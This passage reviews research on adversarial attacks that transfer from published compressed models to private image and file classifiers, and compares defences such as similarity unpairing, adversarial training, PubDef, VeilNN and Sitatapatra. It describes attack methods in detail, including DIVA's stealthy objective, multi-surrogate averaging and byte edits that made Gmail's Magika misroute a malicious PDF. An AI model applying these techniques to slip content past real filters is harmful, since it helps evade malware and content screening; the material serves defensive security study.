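For 8-bit quantization on CIFAR10, quantizing the model before unpairing it works best. The published model keeps its 91% accuracy, and its RFR for PGD falls from 1.00 to 0.31. That is less than half the RFR of a freshly trained ResNet50, and lower than that of the undefended NASNet and SqueezeNet, which are also less accurate than the published model. Accuracy drops to 68% if the company unpairs first and then quantizes, and to 47%, too low for the model to be useful, if it does both at once.

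Rounding alone can't explain the drop to 68%, because the original ResNet50 lost no accuracy when it was rounded. Unpairing probably makes the network more sensitive to rounding. It may do this by stretching the range of the weights, which widens the rounding steps. If the weights in an array run from −1 to 1 and unpairing pushes one of them up to 4, each step grows from about 0.008 to 0.020, and every other weight in that array is rounded more coarsely. The company could try to recover the accuracy by training further with simulated rounding. But such training normally has no penalty on similarity, so it might also bring back some of the old gradients.

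Compressing first lets the company apply unpairing to the model it will release. If training simulates the rounding, the penalty acts on the gradients of the rounded network, which an attacker will try to recover from the released file.

It is also natural to prune before unpairing. Engineers usually retrain a pruned network, and unpairing can replace that retraining as long as the deleted weights stay at zero. If pruning comes second, it deletes the smallest weights regardless of their effect on the gradients, and some of them may be the ones that made the two models differ. Retraining afterwards would then restore accuracy but not the difference between the models.

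Distillation removes the protection if unpairing comes first. A student distilled from an unpaired model was a better surrogate than the ResNet18 that Hong and colleagues distilled without any defence. Combining distillation and unpairing in one run also made transfer worse. The two objectives conflict to some extent, since distillation pushes the student's answers towards the large model's while unpairing pushes its gradients away. The paper's text and tables are inconsistent about both approaches, so it is safest to finish distillation before unpairing the student.

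MobileNetV2, SqueezeNet and NASNet need no compression, so a company can either unpair the finished network or include the penalty during training. These networks also have less to gain from the defence. On CIFAR10, the undefended SqueezeNet and NASNet were already worse surrogates than a ResNet50 that attackers could train themselves. For these two, unpairing either did not help against query attacks or made things worse, although the paper's prose and tables are inconsistent here too. MobileNetV2 has more room for improvement, but only five points of that improvement would matter against an attacker with the same training data.

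With a once-for-all network, a company would prefer to unpair the full network once and then cut every smaller version from it. However, a penalty on the full network's gradients does not directly control the gradients of a sub-network that skips half the layers. The paper's text and results table are also inconsistent about how well this order works. Unpairing each sub-network after cutting it avoids the gradient problem but loses the main attraction of once-for-all networks, that the smaller versions need no further training.

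### The results on ImageNet

The defence was much weaker on ImageNet. PGD's RFR stayed between 0.91 and 0.99, and query attacks still succeeded on 97% to 99% of images. Unpairing also lowered the accuracy of quantized models by one to three percentage points.

| Published model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | RFR for PGD before | RFR for PGD after | RFR for PGD, fresh ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
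| Full-size copy, CIFAR10 | 91% | 91% | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| Quantized, then unpaired, CIFAR10 | 91% | 91% | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.66 |
| Quantized and unpaired, ImageNet | 75% | 72–74% | 1.00 | 0.91–0.99 | 0.74 |

An attacker with an undefended quantized model fooled the ImageNet ResNet50 every time, so the defence lowered the success rate by at most three points. Publishing the unpaired model still raises the success rate of an attacker who starts with nothing by about 60 points, from 38%, and that of an attacker who can train a ResNet50 by at least 10 points, from 87%.

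For a company willing to lose some accuracy, training the small model separately is a better option. Hong and colleagues trained a MobileNetV2 this way, without the defence. It was only one to three points less accurate than the unpaired quantized models, and the query attack succeeded on only 57% of images.

Hong and colleagues reply that longer training or higher learning rates, which make each parameter adjustment larger, should separate the ImageNet models further. This is plausible because ImageNet has a hundred times as many classes as CIFAR10 and much larger images, so fine-tuning may need more time to change the gradients without losing accuracy. They also ran a 25-epoch test on ImageNet.

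Longer unpairing saves little computing power over training a second model, though. Because of the second differentiation, 25 epochs of unpairing take about as much computation as 75 epochs of normal training, and engineers often train a ResNet50 on ImageNet from scratch in about 90. With slightly more computing power, the company could train a second ResNet50 and quantize that, which would lose almost no accuracy and should bring PGD's RFR down to about 0.74. On ImageNet, unpairing would have to do better than this to be worthwhile.

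### How large the improvement is

According to the paper's abstract, unpairing reduces transfer by up to 90% and changes the number of queries by a factor of 10 to 100, though the factors in the introduction are different. The 90% figure is consistent with PGD's RFR for the full-size CIFAR10 copy. The reduction was 69% for the quantized CIFAR10 model and between 1% and 9% on ImageNet.

Factors based on average queries can be large even when the defence stops very few attacks. Suppose a query attack on ImageNet needs 12 queries per image before the defence. Afterwards it fails on 3% of images, each of which counts as 4,000 queries, and still needs 12 for all the others. The average rises to

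$$0.97 \times 12 + 0.03 \times 4{,}000 \approx 132$$

which is an elevenfold increase, although 97% of images are exactly as easy to attack as before. An attacker who has a folder of forbidden pictures and needs only some of them to get through would hardly notice the difference.

### The cost in training

Quantizing a finished network can take minutes and needs few images or none. Unpairing requires the original training data and, on CIFAR10, about as much computation as 60 ordinary epochs. That is still much less than training a new network takes, at least for one published model. But a company that compresses first must unpair each version separately. With different models for a new phone, an old phone and a watch, it would need the equivalent of about 180 epochs, assuming the three networks are of similar size. Every penalty weight that it tries and rejects adds another 60. Unpairing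 before compressing would let one run serve all the devices, but that order gave poor results on CIFAR10.

Some models lose little accuracy from unpairing. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* reports that ten epochs of unpairing did not significantly affect the accuracy of the file-type classifier tested.

Other ways of altering a model need no training. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Your Boundaries*, added random noise to a finished network's weights once, before release, to give each device a different copy. They added the noise first and then rounded the weights to 16 bits, the same order that worked badly for unpairing with 8-bit quantization. Clean accuracy changed by less than 0.01%. At a moderate noise level, the share of attacks that failed to carry over from one copy to another fell only from 58% to 55%. However, rounding to 16 bits changes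 the weights much less than rounding to 8, and Zhang and colleagues chose their noise to preserve accuracy without calculating how it would change the direction of each input gradient.

### Different answers at the same accuracy

A published model can keep its accuracy and still give different answers from the large model. If each is right on 91% of images, they may make exactly the same mistakes, or entirely different ones and so disagree on 18% of images. The unpairing loss rewards the published model for matching the correct labels, but not for making the same mistakes as the large model.

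Software engineers call such changes churn. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) notes that churn that doesn't improve accuracy can disrupt other systems built around the first model. With an image filter, for example, a phone might accept a harmless holiday photo that the server then refuses, and the company would have to explain to the user why its two filters disagree.

Ordinary compression already causes a lot of churn. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) analyses 1,707 comparisons between compressed language models and their originals. The two scores were exactly equal in 145 of them, but in half of these at least 7% of the individual answers had changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. In the most extreme case, a test of 198 questions, the compressed model lost 34 correct answers and gained 34 others, so a third of the results changed. With so few questions,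 the exact tie could be partly due to chance.

*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) describes a relationship in which the expected disagreement between independently trained models roughly equals their error rate. Two independently trained ResNet50s would disagree on about 9% of CIFAR10 images and 25% of ImageNet images. An unpaired model probably disagrees with the large model more than a near-copy would, but less than an independent model would. The company could try to keep the unpaired model's answers close to the large model's by adding a distillation term to the loss, but combining distillation with unpairing made transfer worse in Hong's experiments.

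### Attacks that exploit the disagreement

An attacker can also search for inputs on which the two models disagree. Testers developed this idea to find faults in compressed models before release. *Finding Deviated Behaviors of the Compressed DNN Models for Image Classifications* (2021) presents DFLARE, a tool that looks for images that a compressed model and its original classify differently. In *A Tale of Two Models*, Hao, Awatramani and colleagues (2022) turned the same approach into an attack called DIVA.

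DIVA alters an image so that the model on the device gets it wrong while the original model on the server still gets it right, the reverse of the attacker's goal in Hong's games. This makes the attack hard to investigate, because a large company may maintain thousands of slightly different versions of the model for different phones, and its engineers usually check suspicious images only against the original. If the original classifies the image correctly, they may conclude that no attack took place.

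Let $p_s(y \mid x')$ be the probability that the original model gives the correct class $y$ for the altered image $x'$, and $p_o(y \mid x')$ the probability from the published model. DIVA maximises

$$p_s(y \mid x') - c\,p_o(y \mid x')$$

by the same method as PGD, within the usual cap of 8/255 and in up to 20 steps of 1/255. The number $c$, normally 1, sets how much the attack favours fooling the device over leaving the original undisturbed. In one example, both models at first recognised a picture of a pineapple, with confidences of 100% for the original and 98.5% for the published model, so the expression equalled 0.015. After the attack, the original was still 76.1% confident that it saw a pineapple, while the published model was 79.2% confident that it saw a cairn, a pile of stones. That left at most 20.8% for the pineapple, so the expression had risen to at least 0.55.

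Hao and colleagues tested the attack on three ImageNet classifiers and their 8-bit versions. Quantization lowered the accuracy of one of them, a ResNet50, from 72.1% to 70.1%. One model was right and the other wrong on 8.1% of the test images. The original was right on 1,510 of these and the quantized model on 925. This share ranged from 6.3% to 8.1% across the three quantized models, and from 17.1% to 33.5% for pruned models. It excludes images to which both models gave different wrong labels, so the true disagreement was higher.

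The attacks used 3,000 images that all the relevant models classified correctly. A result counted as a success only if the published model then failed and the original did not.

| Attack on quantized models | What the attacker has | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | Published model | 30–51% |
| DIVA | Both models | 92–97% |
| DIVA | Published model only | 71–96% |
| DIVA | Neither model's parameters | 30–77% |

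DIVA, which also tries to leave the original model undisturbed, fooled the quantized model on 95% to 97% of images, only slightly less often than PGD, at 98% to 99%. On pruned models, DIVA succeeded at least 97.8% of the time. PGD's success rate was much closer to DIVA's on pruned models than on quantized ones, probably because pruned models differ more from their originals.

An attacker with only the published model has to build a stand-in for the original. Hao and colleagues did this by reversing the usual direction of distillation, training a full-precision network with the same architecture to imitate the quantized one. They used 12,811 images that were not in the training data for the company's models, then ran DIVA on the stand-in and the quantized model. Their success rates may overstate how often the attack would work against a company that trains its model from scratch, because the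 stand-in started, where possible, from the same kind of public pretrained network that the researchers had fine-tuned to make the "secret" original.

The attack also worked on a face-recognition model for 150 celebrities, which the researchers converted to run on a phone-type processor. The original was 99.4% accurate and the 8-bit version 99.0%, yet DIVA succeeded on 98% of images when it had access to both models. In one case the original still recognised the actor Nicolas Cage, but the version for the device, which would control the lock in a door camera, identified him as Jerry Seinfeld with 95.7% confidence.

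When Hao and colleagues started from a ResNet50 trained to resist adversarial examples, DIVA's success rate fell to 12.8%, compared with 10.5% for PGD. The quantized model was still only about 22% accurate under either attack. The researchers think adversarial training brings the two models' decision boundaries closer, which leaves less room to fool one without fooling the other.

### What unpairing does to this risk

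Hao and colleagues did not test unpaired models, but the geometry suggests that unpairing makes attacks like theirs easier. Suppose the two models' input gradients are equally long, with a cosine of $\cos\varphi$ between them. To raise the published model's loss while lowering the large model's, an attacker can step along the difference between the gradients. For a small step, the published model's loss then rises by

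$$\sqrt{\frac{1-\cos\varphi}{2}}$$

of what a step along its own gradient would achieve, and the large model's loss falls by the same amount. With a cosine of 0.9 this fraction is 0.22. With a cosine of 0 it is 0.71, and the attacker doesn't even need the large model's gradient, because an ordinary attack on the published model leaves the large model's loss roughly unchanged. A company that unpairs its models successfully has therefore given every PGD attack on its phones the stealth that DIVA was designed to provide.

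How much this matters depends on which model makes the final decision. For an upload filter, an attacker gains nothing by fooling the model on the phone if the one on the server still blocks the picture. But a filter that protects a child's phone may have no server checking its decisions, and the company might learn of an attack only from complaints that it can't reproduce on its own machines.

The simplest remedy is to keep every released version and check complaints against the version on the user's phone. Where privacy rules allow a company to run both models on the same image, it could also treat a large gap between their confidence scores as a warning of an attack. In Hao's tests on quantized models, the average gap for the correct class was about 8 percentage points on ordinary images and 57 to 72 points on images altered by DIVA. The company wouldn't know the correct class, so it would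 have to compare the models' confidence in whichever class the large model chose. The pruned models differed from their originals by 10 to 36 points even on unaltered images. If unpairing has a similar effect, the warning would either produce many more false alarms or need a threshold so high that it misses some attacks.

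## Adversarial training and altered copies as alternatives

Unpairing changes only the published model. Other defences change the large model or give each device its own altered copy. The choice determines which model loses accuracy and which attackers the defence can stop.

### Adversarial training of the large model

Adversarial training is the standard way to make a single model hard to fool. Ordinary training lowers the loss on images as they are. Adversarial training, in the form that Mądry and colleagues gave it, lowers the loss on the worst version of each image that the cap allows:

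$$\min_\theta\; \operatorname{mean}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

For every batch, the training program runs PGD on the current model to find a harmful change $\delta$, then adjusts the parameters so that the model classifies the altered images correctly. Hong and colleagues used seven PGD steps per batch, with the usual cap of 8/255 on $\delta$. Each step needs its own backpropagation, so training takes roughly eight times as much computation as usual. It also reduced their CIFAR10 ResNet50's accuracy on ordinary images from 91% to 80%.

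They then made small versions of this robust model and used them as surrogates to attack it. They also used adversarial training for the fresh ResNet50 and the compact networks trained from scratch. The last column repeats the earlier results for ordinary models.

| Attacker's surrogate | Its accuracy | RFR, PGD | Fooling rate, robust large model | Fooling rate, ordinary large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
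| None | – | – | 23% | 28% |
| Fresh ResNet50 | 80.2% | 0.65 | 49% | 82% |
| Quantized to 8 bits | 80.2% | 1.00 | 64% | 100% |
| Pruned | 76.8% | 0.80 | 53% | 100% |
| MobileNetV2 from scratch | 80.8% | 0.61 | 47% | 87% |
| SqueezeNet from scratch | 78.2% | 0.62 | 48% | 67% |
| NASNet from scratch | 75.2% | 0.52 | 43% | 67% |
| Distilled into ResNet18 | 87.7% | 0.05 | 25% | 85% |
| Distilled into NASNet | 81.0% | 0.10 | 26% | 62% |

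A quantized copy of a robust model is still a perfect surrogate for it, and a pruned copy is nearly as good. However, an RFR of 1.00 represents a smaller loss of accuracy here, because it compares the transferred attack with a white-box attack that is weaker against a robust model. If white-box PGD lowered the robust model's accuracy by 40 points instead of 92, an RFR of 1.00 would mean a loss of only 40 points. The query attack also becomes harder. Even with the quantized copy, it fails on 36% of images and needs about 1,475 queries on average, up from 14. Publishing that copy adds 41 points to the success rate of an attacker who starts with nothing, compared with 72 for ordinary models.

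RobNet, a network design that an automated search selected for robustness, gave much the same results. After adversarial training, it was 77% accurate, its quantized copy had an RFR of 1.00, and query attacks that used a quantized or pruned copy succeeded on 45% to 55% of images.

The distilled models are the exception. The ResNet18 student is more accurate than its robust teacher, presumably because it learned from ordinary images and so lost the teacher's robustness. An attacker gains little from using it as a surrogate, which adds only two points to the fooling rate. By this measure a company could publish it safely, but the company's server would run a less accurate model than its customers' phones. Hong's rules also forbid any loss of quality in the large model.

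### Adversarial training of the published model

Hong and colleagues also tried adversarially training only the published models, leaving the large model undefended at 92% accuracy. The RFR for PGD was then 0.22 to 0.42, and query attacks fooled the large model on 44% to 59% of images. The published models were 10 to 18 percentage points less accurate than undefended ones.

The paper compares these robust models with an unpaired ResNet50, which has 93% accuracy and a fooling rate of 34%, and concludes that unpairing protects better. But that ResNet50 is a full-size model. With MobileNetV2, a network small enough for a phone, the result is different:

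| Published MobileNetV2 | Accuracy | RFR, PGD | Fooling rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 93% | 0.76 | 89% |
| Unpaired | 92% | 0.35 | 75% |
| Adversarially trained | 82% | 0.22 | 44% |

Adversarial training protects better than altered copies here, but it lowers accuracy by about ten points more. Few companies would accept that loss, since the phone's filter would make more than twice as many mistakes.

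Robust distillation is meant to make a model both smaller and more robust. The student learns to give, on adversarially altered images, the answers that its teacher gives on the originals. A ResNet18 that Hong and colleagues distilled this way reached only 72% accuracy, with an RFR of 0.26 for PGD and a fooling rate of 44%. A ResNet18 that they distilled normally and then unpaired had 84% accuracy and almost the same fooling rate (43%). Robust distillation therefore gave about the same protection against query attacks and somewhat better protection against PGD, but its accuracy was 12 points lower.

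### When a robust model is the better surrogate

A robust published model protects an ordinary server but can endanger other robust models. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) adversarially trained 36 image architectures on ImageNet. Their main test used four small networks as surrogates and eight larger ones as targets, each in an ordinary and a robust version, and attacked 2,000 images. The table gives the targets' average accuracy, so low numbers mean the attack transferred well.

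| Surrogate | Ordinary targets | Robust targets |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 78.3% | 64.3% |
| Ordinary | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Robust | 26.6% | 13.2% |

Attacks built on robust surrogates did more damage to both kinds of target. Awad and colleagues suggest an explanation based on which parts of a picture influence each model's answer. For a photograph of an ostrich, a robust network relied on the head, body and legs, while an ordinary one relied on feather texture and patches of background. Many models use an animal's shape, so an attack on shape should work against many of them.

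Awad and colleagues' result for ordinary targets seems to contradict Hong's, but their attacks were much stronger. They let each pixel value change by up to 16 levels, twice Hong's cap, and their robust models had been trained against changes of only 2 levels. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) object to caps as large as 16 levels because such changes can spoil a picture for any model, whether or not the models share weaknesses. They prefer a cap of 4 levels (4/255) and still find that attacks transfer between robust models, even those with different architectures. They also find that attacks can transfer poorly between two models with the same architecture if only one is robust.

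Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, tested nine attacks on a large collection of models, with perturbations capped at 8/255 on CIFAR10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. The attacks worked best when the surrogate and the target were both defended or both undefended. Against undefended targets, attacks built on undefended surrogates reduced accuracy by 49 points more on CIFAR10, and 25 points more on ImageNet, than attacks built on the best defended surrogate. Against defended targets, defended surrogates did better, by about 5 points on CIFAR10 and 2 points on ImageNet.

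Even in Awad's data, ordinary surrogates worked better than robust ones against ordinary targets when the small and large networks came from the same family, as they usually do when a company publishes a small version of its model. Attacks built on the small ordinary DenseNet cut the large ordinary one's accuracy to 8%, compared with 12% for attacks built on the small robust DenseNet. The figures were 14% and 23% for EfficientNet, and 34% and 39% for vision transformers. When both networks were robust, accuracy fell to 6% or 7% in all three families. A company that adversarially trains both models therefore loses most of the protection it would get from training only one.

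Fenaux and colleagues conclude that a company can gain by keeping secret whether its model is defended. Publishing a quantized or pruned copy reveals this, since anyone can run a PGD attack on the copy and see how well it resists.

### Training the large model against known surrogates

A company that publishes a model knows which surrogate an attacker will start from, and could train its server model to resist attacks crafted on that surrogate. Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) developed this kind of training in *PubDef* for a slightly different situation, in which the attacker downloads public models that others have trained for the same task. *PubDef* assumes that the attacker cannot train or fine-tune a network or run query attacks.

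PubDef minimises, averaged over the training images,

$$L(f_s, x, y) + \sum_i \pi_i\, L(f_s, x'_i, y)$$

where $x'_i$ is a version of the image that fools public model $i$, and the weights $\pi_i$ add up to 1. In standard adversarial training, the harmful changes depend on the model under training, so the program has to find new ones at every step. In PubDef they depend only on the public models, so the company can prepare them once and reuse them. By the researchers' estimate, 50 epochs of PubDef take about as long as 26 epochs of adversarial training.

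Sitawarin and colleagues found that they did not need to train against every public model. For CIFAR10, they used four: an ordinary network, two adversarially trained in different ways, and one trained to tolerate damaged images. They made the training examples with plain PGD, then tested the resulting model against 264 combinations of 24 public models and 11 attacks. The table shows accuracy under the most successful combination.

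| Large model | CIFAR10, no attack | CIFAR10, worst attack | ImageNet, no attack | ImageNet, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 96.3% | 0.0% | 80.4% | 0.0% |
| Best adversarially trained | 85.3% | 68.8% | 63.0% | 36.2% |
| PubDef | 96.1% | 88.6% | 78.6% | 63.0% |

Almost all of the 264 attacks were new to the defended model, but on CIFAR10 the most effective one succeeded only 1.7 percentage points more often than the most effective of the four it had trained on. Sitawarin and colleagues suspect that transferable attacks all lie in a fairly small set of directions, so a model that learns to resist a few of them also resists the rest.

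The protection depends heavily on assumptions about the attacker. White-box PGD reduces the defended model's accuracy to 0%, and Square, a query attack that needs no surrogate, reduces it to 8.8% within 1,000 queries. Adding random noise to the inputs raises accuracy under Square to 79.8% but lowers accuracy on unattacked inputs to 88.9%. The attacker in Game B can use queries and fine-tune the published model, and PubDef's threat model excludes both.

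Sitawarin and colleagues did not test a surrogate derived from the private model, so it is unknown how well PubDef would work against attacks made using a published small version. A company could train the large model, make the small one from it, and then retrain the large one against attacks on the small one. But it could not safely release a quantized copy of the retrained model in the next version of the app, because that copy would contain the defended model's own weights, and PubDef does not protect against an attacker who has those.

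### A different copy for every device

In many apps, the target is the model on another user's phone, not the server. An attacker extracts the model from their own phone and uses it to craft adversarial examples. These transfer perfectly because every phone holds an identical copy.

VeilNN, which Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) present in *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others*, sends every user a differently altered copy and keeps the original private. It makes three kinds of change:

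- It adds groups of units whose effects cancel out. Two added units might compute the same value, for instance, while the next layer multiplies one by 0.5 and the other by −0.5. VeilNN then disturbs the weights slightly, because software that compresses networks could otherwise find the redundant units and remove them.
- It alters the strength of each layer. Any weight matrix can be written as $W = U\Sigma V^\top$, where $\Sigma$ contains the singular values, which set how much the layer stretches its input in different directions. Each copy gets its own random changes to these values.
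- It splits layers into parallel parts, merges separate layers, and inserts new ones that together return their input unchanged.

Splitting and merging a network's layers is meant to prevent someone who has collected several copies from lining up their weights and recovering the original. It cannot stop adversarial examples, because the network still computes the same function and so has the same input gradients.

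The changes to the singular values are what should make attacks fail. Zhang and colleagues estimate the cosine between the attack directions of two copies as

$$\cos\theta = \frac{\sum_i s_i t_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i s_i^2\,\sum_i t_i^2}}$$

where $s_i$ and $t_i$ are the copies' singular values. Small changes have very little effect on this formula. If no value moves by more than 10%, the cosine is at least 0.98, and even with changes of up to 50% it is at least 0.6. The protection that they measured must come from large changes, or from changes that build up over many layers.

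At the recommended settings, VeilNN's altered copies resisted 49.19% of attacks on average and lost about 3.3 points of accuracy. About half of the attacks on another user's copy still succeeded: 42% for FGSM, 56% for PGD, 52% for Carlini-Wagner, 49% for the query attack HopSkipJump and 54% for Ghost, a method designed to transfer. VeilNN did better than retraining the model for each device. As the attacks grew stronger, its resistance fell from 57% to 35%, while retrained models' resistance fell from 44% to 30%.

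Adversarial training scored 0% in the same comparison. Every phone runs an identical copy of the model, so an image that fools one fools them all. But a score of exactly zero suggests that the test counted only images that had already fooled the first phone. If so, it left out the attacks that adversarial training stops on that phone.

Attacks made with one device's copy fooled the original 41.61% of the time, which is the most relevant result for a company that also runs the original on its server. Attacks made with the original fooled the devices' copies 80.03% of the time, so an old release containing the unaltered model would undo most of this protection, as it would with unpairing.

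The evidence for VeilNN is limited. Some tests used small, old designs, including a simple multilayer network and AlexNet from 2012, and the headline averages combine these with modern networks. Zhang and colleagues treat Ghost as the natural attack for someone who knows the defence, but they started each attack from a single copy, so they did not test collusion between customers.

*Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Buyers* (2021), the source of the collusion attack, reports far better figures for a method that rewrites a model's parameters without further training. On a collection of traffic signs, HopSkipJump examples made on one copy fooled another 0.5% of the time, compared with 6.5% for independently trained copies. Even the higher rate is low because HopSkipJump, like DeepFool, searches for the smallest change that works, so its examples transfer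 poorly.

### Building a secret key into the model

Shumailov, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Sitatapatra*, consider a manufacturer that sells similar cameras to households and to banks. A burglar could buy the home camera and use it to prepare an attack on the bank's. Their defence gives each family of cameras a secret key that affects its network.

A "detector" after each layer checks whether the activations stay within limits set by the key. One key in the paper is $2x^2+3x+5<6$. Activations here are never negative, so this key allows only values below about 0.28. Training penalises larger values until ordinary images hardly ever produce them, and the camera raises an alarm when a larger value appears. A "guard" also rescales each layer's channels, using random numbers that the key generates, so that networks with different keys develop different gradients. These additions increase computation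 by 0.6% to 7.5%.

In tests on CIFAR10 with two ResNet18s that had different keys, the second network detected most of the strongest attacks but missed most of the weaker ones. Carlini-Wagner examples reduced its accuracy to between 9% and 21%, but it detected more than 95% of them. PGD examples reduced its accuracy from 94% to 61%, and FGSM examples with a cap of 0.05 (about 13 pixel levels) reduced it to 45%. The network detected fewer than 1% of the examples from each of these two attacks. An attacker who knew about the detector would aim for this moderate damage to avoid detection.

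It is unclear how much accuracy the keyed networks lose. The paper gives the same clean accuracies for them as for the ordinary networks, to two decimal places, which suggests that someone copied the row from one table to the other.

Similar keys give little protection. Adversarial examples made for a network with the key $2x^2+4x+5<6$, which allows values up to about 0.22, worked almost as well on the network with the limit of 0.28. Every key also requires its own training run. Shumailov and colleagues therefore suggest a separate key for each bank and a few dozen for the mass market. They consider a separate key for every cheap device impractical.

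Keys can also help a company trace an attack. A classifier trained on adversarial images could often identify which network an attacker had used. When it attributed an FGSM image to either of two clearly different keys, it was right 90% of the time, but it was right only about half the time for two similar keys.

### Which model the company has to change

| Defence | Model changed | Accuracy lost | Main weakness |
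|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training of the large model | Private | 11 points | Quantized copies are still perfect surrogates |
| PubDef | Private | 0.2 points on CIFAR10, 1.8 on ImageNet | Query attacks, and attackers who train their own surrogate |
| Adversarial training of the published model | Public | 10–18 points | Good surrogate for other robust models |
| Robust distillation | Public | About 16 points | Accuracy too low for most uses |
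| VeilNN | Each copy | About 3.3 points | Half of attacks succeed, and 80% if the original leaks |
| Sitatapatra | Each family of copies | Unclear | Moderate attacks that set off no alarm |

A company that will not change its large model cannot use adversarial training or PubDef. One that can accept a small loss of accuracy on the server has good reason to try PubDef, which reduces accuracy far less than adversarial training and does not weaken the model on the phone. It could also unpair the published model, since PubDef changes the large model and unpairing changes the small one.

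Altered copies suit a company whose customers need protection from one another. They protect the server less, because an attacker needs only one copy to prepare an attack on it. Giving out many copies may even make the server easier to attack, because an attacker could average the copies' input gradients, as with several unpaired releases.

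## The Gmail file-type classifier: defences tested against attackers who know them

Few of the defences described so far have been tested against an adaptive attacker, who knows which defence a company uses and designs the attack around it. The most thorough test of this kind involved Magika, a small neural network that Gmail uses to identify the file type of each email attachment. Google also published Magika without compressing or altering it, so the published model was a perfect surrogate for the one on Google's servers.

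In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) attacked this model and then tried six defences, most of them against an attacker who knew the defence. Seven of the ten researchers had helped build Magika. Another, Nicholas Carlini, had helped invent similarity unpairing.

### Magika's role in Gmail

Gmail's most thorough malware scanners take too much time and computing power to run on every attachment. Gmail therefore first checks each file for signs of known malware. Magika and some older tools then identify the file's type, and Gmail sends the file to a specialised scanner for that type. If an attacker can make Magika misclassify a malicious PDF, Gmail may never send it to the PDF scanner.

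In *Magika*, Fratantonio, Invernizzi and colleagues (2024) describe a network whose weights take up about 1 MB. It reads only 512 bytes from each of the beginning, middle and end of a file. They trained it on 24 million files of 113 types, and it scored 99% on average on a measure that combines missed files with false alarms. Training took just under seven days on one consumer graphics card, so an attacker can train similar networks.

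Fratantonio and colleagues warned that attackers could use the open Magika model to find small changes to files that would mislead it. Google announced the model's release in *Magika AI powered fast and efficient file type identification* (2024), where it also disclosed that it used Magika to route files in Gmail. An attacker could therefore download the parameters and know where Google was using them. Nasr and colleagues checked this by sending a few files through Gmail, which handled them as the published model predicted.

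### What a few changed bytes achieved

A file's bytes can't be changed slightly in the way a pixel can be made slightly brighter, because neighbouring byte values can mean unrelated things. Nasr and colleagues therefore adapted an attack on language models. It uses the input gradient to shortlist promising changes, tries many of them and keeps the best.

The researchers measured the attack by the number of bytes changed, which shows only how easily the model goes wrong. Unlike the cap on pixel changes, this number doesn't limit a real attacker, because nobody looks at an attachment's bytes, and an attacker can change a thousand of them as long as the malware still works.

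The researchers tested 1,130 files, ten of each type. Changing five bytes was enough to fool Magika on about 90% of them, although some of these changes would have damaged the files. A second test covered seven common formats, including PDF, ZIP and Word documents, and allowed only changes that left the file working. Changing thirteen bytes, less than 1% of what Magika reads, was enough to fool it on 90% of these files, and changing more bytes fooled it on all of them.

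The 1,130 files came from Magika's test set. When Fratantonio and colleagues collected files for this set from VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs, they left out any that a program had flagged. The results therefore come mostly from harmless files. Real malware might be somewhat easier or harder to disguise, though the attack does not depend on what the file does.

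The 90% figure also measures how often Magika made mistakes, not how often malware got through Gmail. For the full system, Nasr and colleagues describe a demonstration with one malicious PDF, which shows that the attack can work from end to end but not how often. They chose the file because popular antivirus programs did not recognise it. They had to fool the older file-type tools as well as Magika. They also had to remove the file's extension, because Gmail appeared to send any file ending in ".pdf" to the PDF scanner regardless of Magika's classification. Gmail then delivered the file to a second account the researchers controlled. It opened normally on one version of Linux, but on many computers the recipient would have to restore the extension first.

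### Retraining the private model

When testing the defences, Nasr and colleagues assumed that Google would stop using the published parameters in Gmail. The attacker would still know Magika's design, its training code and the defence, and could collect similar training files. Only the private model's parameters, the random numbers used in training and any secret keys would stay hidden.

The simplest defence is to train Magika again from different random starting weights and use the new version in Gmail. When the attacker prepared changes on one such model and tried them on another, changing ten bytes succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 90% when the attacker had the target's own parameters.

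The attacker can respond by training several surrogates and looking for changes that fool them all. With $N$ surrogates $f_1, \dots, f_N$, the attack raises their average loss on the altered file $x'$:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(f_i, x', y)$$

Even one additional model helped considerably. With more, the success rate approached that of an attack on the private model's own parameters.

A simple calculation shows why. Suppose that the input gradients of any two of these models, including the private one, have a cosine of $\rho$. If the attacker scales the surrogates' gradients to the same length and averages them, the cosine between the average and the private model's gradient is

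$$\frac{\rho\sqrt{N}}{\sqrt{1+(N-1)\rho}}$$

| Surrogates | Cosine if $\rho = 0.3$ | Cosine if $\rho = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| 16 | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| 512 | 0.55 | 0.31 |

The unrelated parts of the gradients cancel, as they do when an attacker averages several unpaired releases. The first few surrogates help most, and the cosine can never exceed $\sqrt{\rho}$. The formula is only a rough guide for files, because changing a byte is not a small step.

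Experiments on images show a similar pattern. *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports attacks that used up to 64 surrogates of many designs to make classifiers assign images a chosen wrong label. The success rate rose with the logarithm of the number of surrogates, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. The same held for defended targets, including adversarially trained ones, even though the surrogates were ordinary networks. With many surrogates, simple averaging can fail because the gradients cancel almost completely, so the attacks needed methods that favour directions common to the surrogates.

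### Changing the design or the input

Google could also give the private model a different architecture from the public one. Attacks built on a single surrogate then transferred less well than attacks between models of the same design. The attacker responded by training surrogates with varied numbers and sizes of layers and keeping those with at least 95% accuracy. This improved the attack, but Nasr and colleagues do not think it would guarantee success against a company with a lot of computing power.

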